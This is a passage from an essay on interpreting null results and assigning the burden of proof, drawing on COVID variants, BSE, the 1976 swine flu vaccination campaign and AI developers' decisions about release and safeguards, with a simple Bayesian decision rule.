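|---|---|---|
| "There is no evidence that it is deadlier" | Nobody has established an increase | Sounds the same whether or not anyone has looked |
| "There is no evidence either way" | The question is open | Hides the little that the study did find |
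| "We have not ruled out that it is deadlier" | An increase is possible | Remains true of some tiny increase, however good the evidence |
| "The risk of death could be up to 2.8 times as high, and we expect better figures in January" | How large an increase is still possible, and when to check again | Readers may take 2.8 as a forecast |

The last wording is the most useful because the public can see when later data improves on it. For example, the upper limit might fall from 2.8 to 1.3, whereas "no evidence" would stay the same. People can also tell from the date when the statement will be outdated, and can more easily notice if officials fail to produce the promised figures.

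Publishing only the upper limit would invite headlines about deaths nearly tripling. The agency should therefore give the counts and the central estimate as well:

> In our first comparison, 12 of 1,340 people with the new variant died, and 10 of 1,360 people with other variants died. The risk of death with the new variant could be anything from about half to nearly three times the risk with other variants, and our best estimate is that it is about 20% higher. We expect a larger comparison in January.

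If nobody has compared the variants, officials have no upper limit to publish, so Alexander's phrase "no evidence either way" is better. If the records are incomplete, as PHE's early hospital figures were, officials must also say so.

Kaur recommends much the same for AI models. When testers looking for a rare harm see no harmful outputs, the developer should report that result along with the upper limit on the harm's rate. The developer also has to say what test comes next and when, because people don't understand a model better just because time passes.

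### When a null result is enough to go ahead

Better wording tells people how much is unknown, but somebody still has to decide whether to act. The decision rule that Kaur proposes, which served above to assess the invented Cedar 4 model, comes from comparing the expected costs of two mistakes. If the probability of danger is p, going ahead has an expected cost of p times the cost of missing a real danger. Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a needless delay. Going ahead is the better choice when:

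p / (1 − p) ≤ 1 / L

Here L is the cost of missing a real danger divided by the cost of a needless delay. The left-hand side is the odds of danger after the study. By Bayes' rule, with odds of O beforehand, a null result justifies going ahead only if:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O)

With L at 100 and even odds, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower. A study with 24% power, like PHE's first comparison of deaths, has a 76% chance of a null result if the danger is real and a 95% chance if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 0.76/0.95, or 0.8. Reaching 0.01 would take 21 independent null results of this kind, or one null result from a study with about 99% power.

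A weak study could change very few decisions. If L is 100, someone who starts with a probability of danger below about 1% can go ahead without any study. A null result with a ratio of 0.8 raises that limit to about 1.2%, so it should change the decision only for people who start between those two figures. Anyone who starts above 1.2% should still wait.

The rule also shows why both halves of Southwood's conclusion mattered. "Most unlikely" describes the odds that BSE could infect people, and "extremely serious" describes the harm if that judgment was wrong. Suppose the chance of human infection was one in 100, and missing the danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless precaution. L × O is then about 10, so precautions were justified unless new evidence cut the odds to about a tenth of that level. Ministers repeated only the first half of the conclusion, which made the precautions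 look unnecessary.

L is a judgment, so people who agree about the evidence may still disagree about L. It also depends on the precaution and the length of the delay. Asking laboratories to sequence more samples costs little, so a weak suspicion justifies it, but closing schools needs much stronger grounds. If missing the danger would do 1,000 units of harm and each week of delay does 10, L is 100 when a decisive study is due in one week, but only 10 when it is due in ten. Officials therefore need to know when the next result is due, both to make their own decisions and to inform the public.

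### The cost of a false alarm

In early 1976 a soldier died during an influenza outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a swine influenza virus that resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and more than 200 soldiers turned out to have caught it. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States.

Vaccination began on 1 October. By mid-December, when the government suspended the campaign, about 45 million people had received the vaccine. Doctors had begun to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis from which most patients recover. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people, or about 450 in all. There was no pandemic, and the virus does not appear to have spread beyond the base.

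It was reasonable to prepare for a pandemic in March 1976, when nobody knew whether the virus would spread and a vaccine would take months to make. The decision to start injections in October is harder to defend. Suppose that the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, and that a pandemic virus had only a 10% chance of going unseen elsewhere until October. The absence of cases elsewhere would then have reduced the probability of a pandemic to about 1%. Officials who reassured the public about BSE relied too heavily on a null result, but the null result in 1976 was informative and deserved more weight than officials gave it.

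Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding at the same time to make the vaccine and to use it. The government could have made and stored the doses, and specified in advance which signs of spread would trigger vaccination. That would have kept most of the protection with much less risk.

A more general objection to precaution is that nobody can ever prove that something is safe. The CDC demands such proof in its new text on vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, the agency calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do. No amount of research could meet that standard, since no study can exclude every possible effect,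 however small.

The objection applies to demands for absolute proof, but not to demands for a stated amount of evidence. Someone who calls for a precaution should name the margin they would accept and the likelihood ratio that would persuade them, so that a large enough study can meet the demand. If no conceivable result would satisfy them, they are asking for a permanent ban and should defend it as one.

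### Who has to prove what?

A new variant spreads without anyone's approval, so in practice the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's lives because of it. Governments often meet that burden with evidence about spread before they know how severe the variant is, as Johnson did when he announced the stay-at-home order over Alpha. Such an order is very disruptive, but a variant that spreads faster can fill hospitals even if it is no more severe.

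In November 2021 Britain and other countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days of hearing about Omicron. The restrictions stranded travellers and hurt tourism, and South Africa complained that it was being punished for reporting the variant promptly. Such treatment could make other countries slower to report the next variant. Britain removed the last countries from its list on 15 December because Omicron was already spreading at home, not because anyone had shown it to be mild. The Imperial team published its first report on Omicron's severity the next day.

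AI developers have more control, since they choose when to release a model and hold most of the evidence about it. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on them. The leading developers partly accepted it in 2025, when they strengthened safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would give dangerous help with biology. Such safeguards also hinder some legitimate users. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will also block some vaccine researchers, and limits on a model's hacking skills can keep those skills from people who defend networks.

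It is less clear when these safeguards should end. When Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, it said it might relax them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. But somebody has to pay for research into a model's uplift, and the evidence may come too late to help, as Active Site's laboratory trial showed. A precaution adopted because nobody can rule out a danger may therefore last as long as the model is in use. This does modest harm if the safeguard is a narrow filter, but a lot if it prevents most of the people who want a useful model from using it.

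Developers bear much of the loss from a delayed release, because they miss sales and fall behind rivals, but only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. If they choose L themselves, they are likely to set it lower than the public would, and so to accept weaker evidence. Regulators could correct for this by setting both the standard of evidence and the result that would allow a developer to lift a safeguard.
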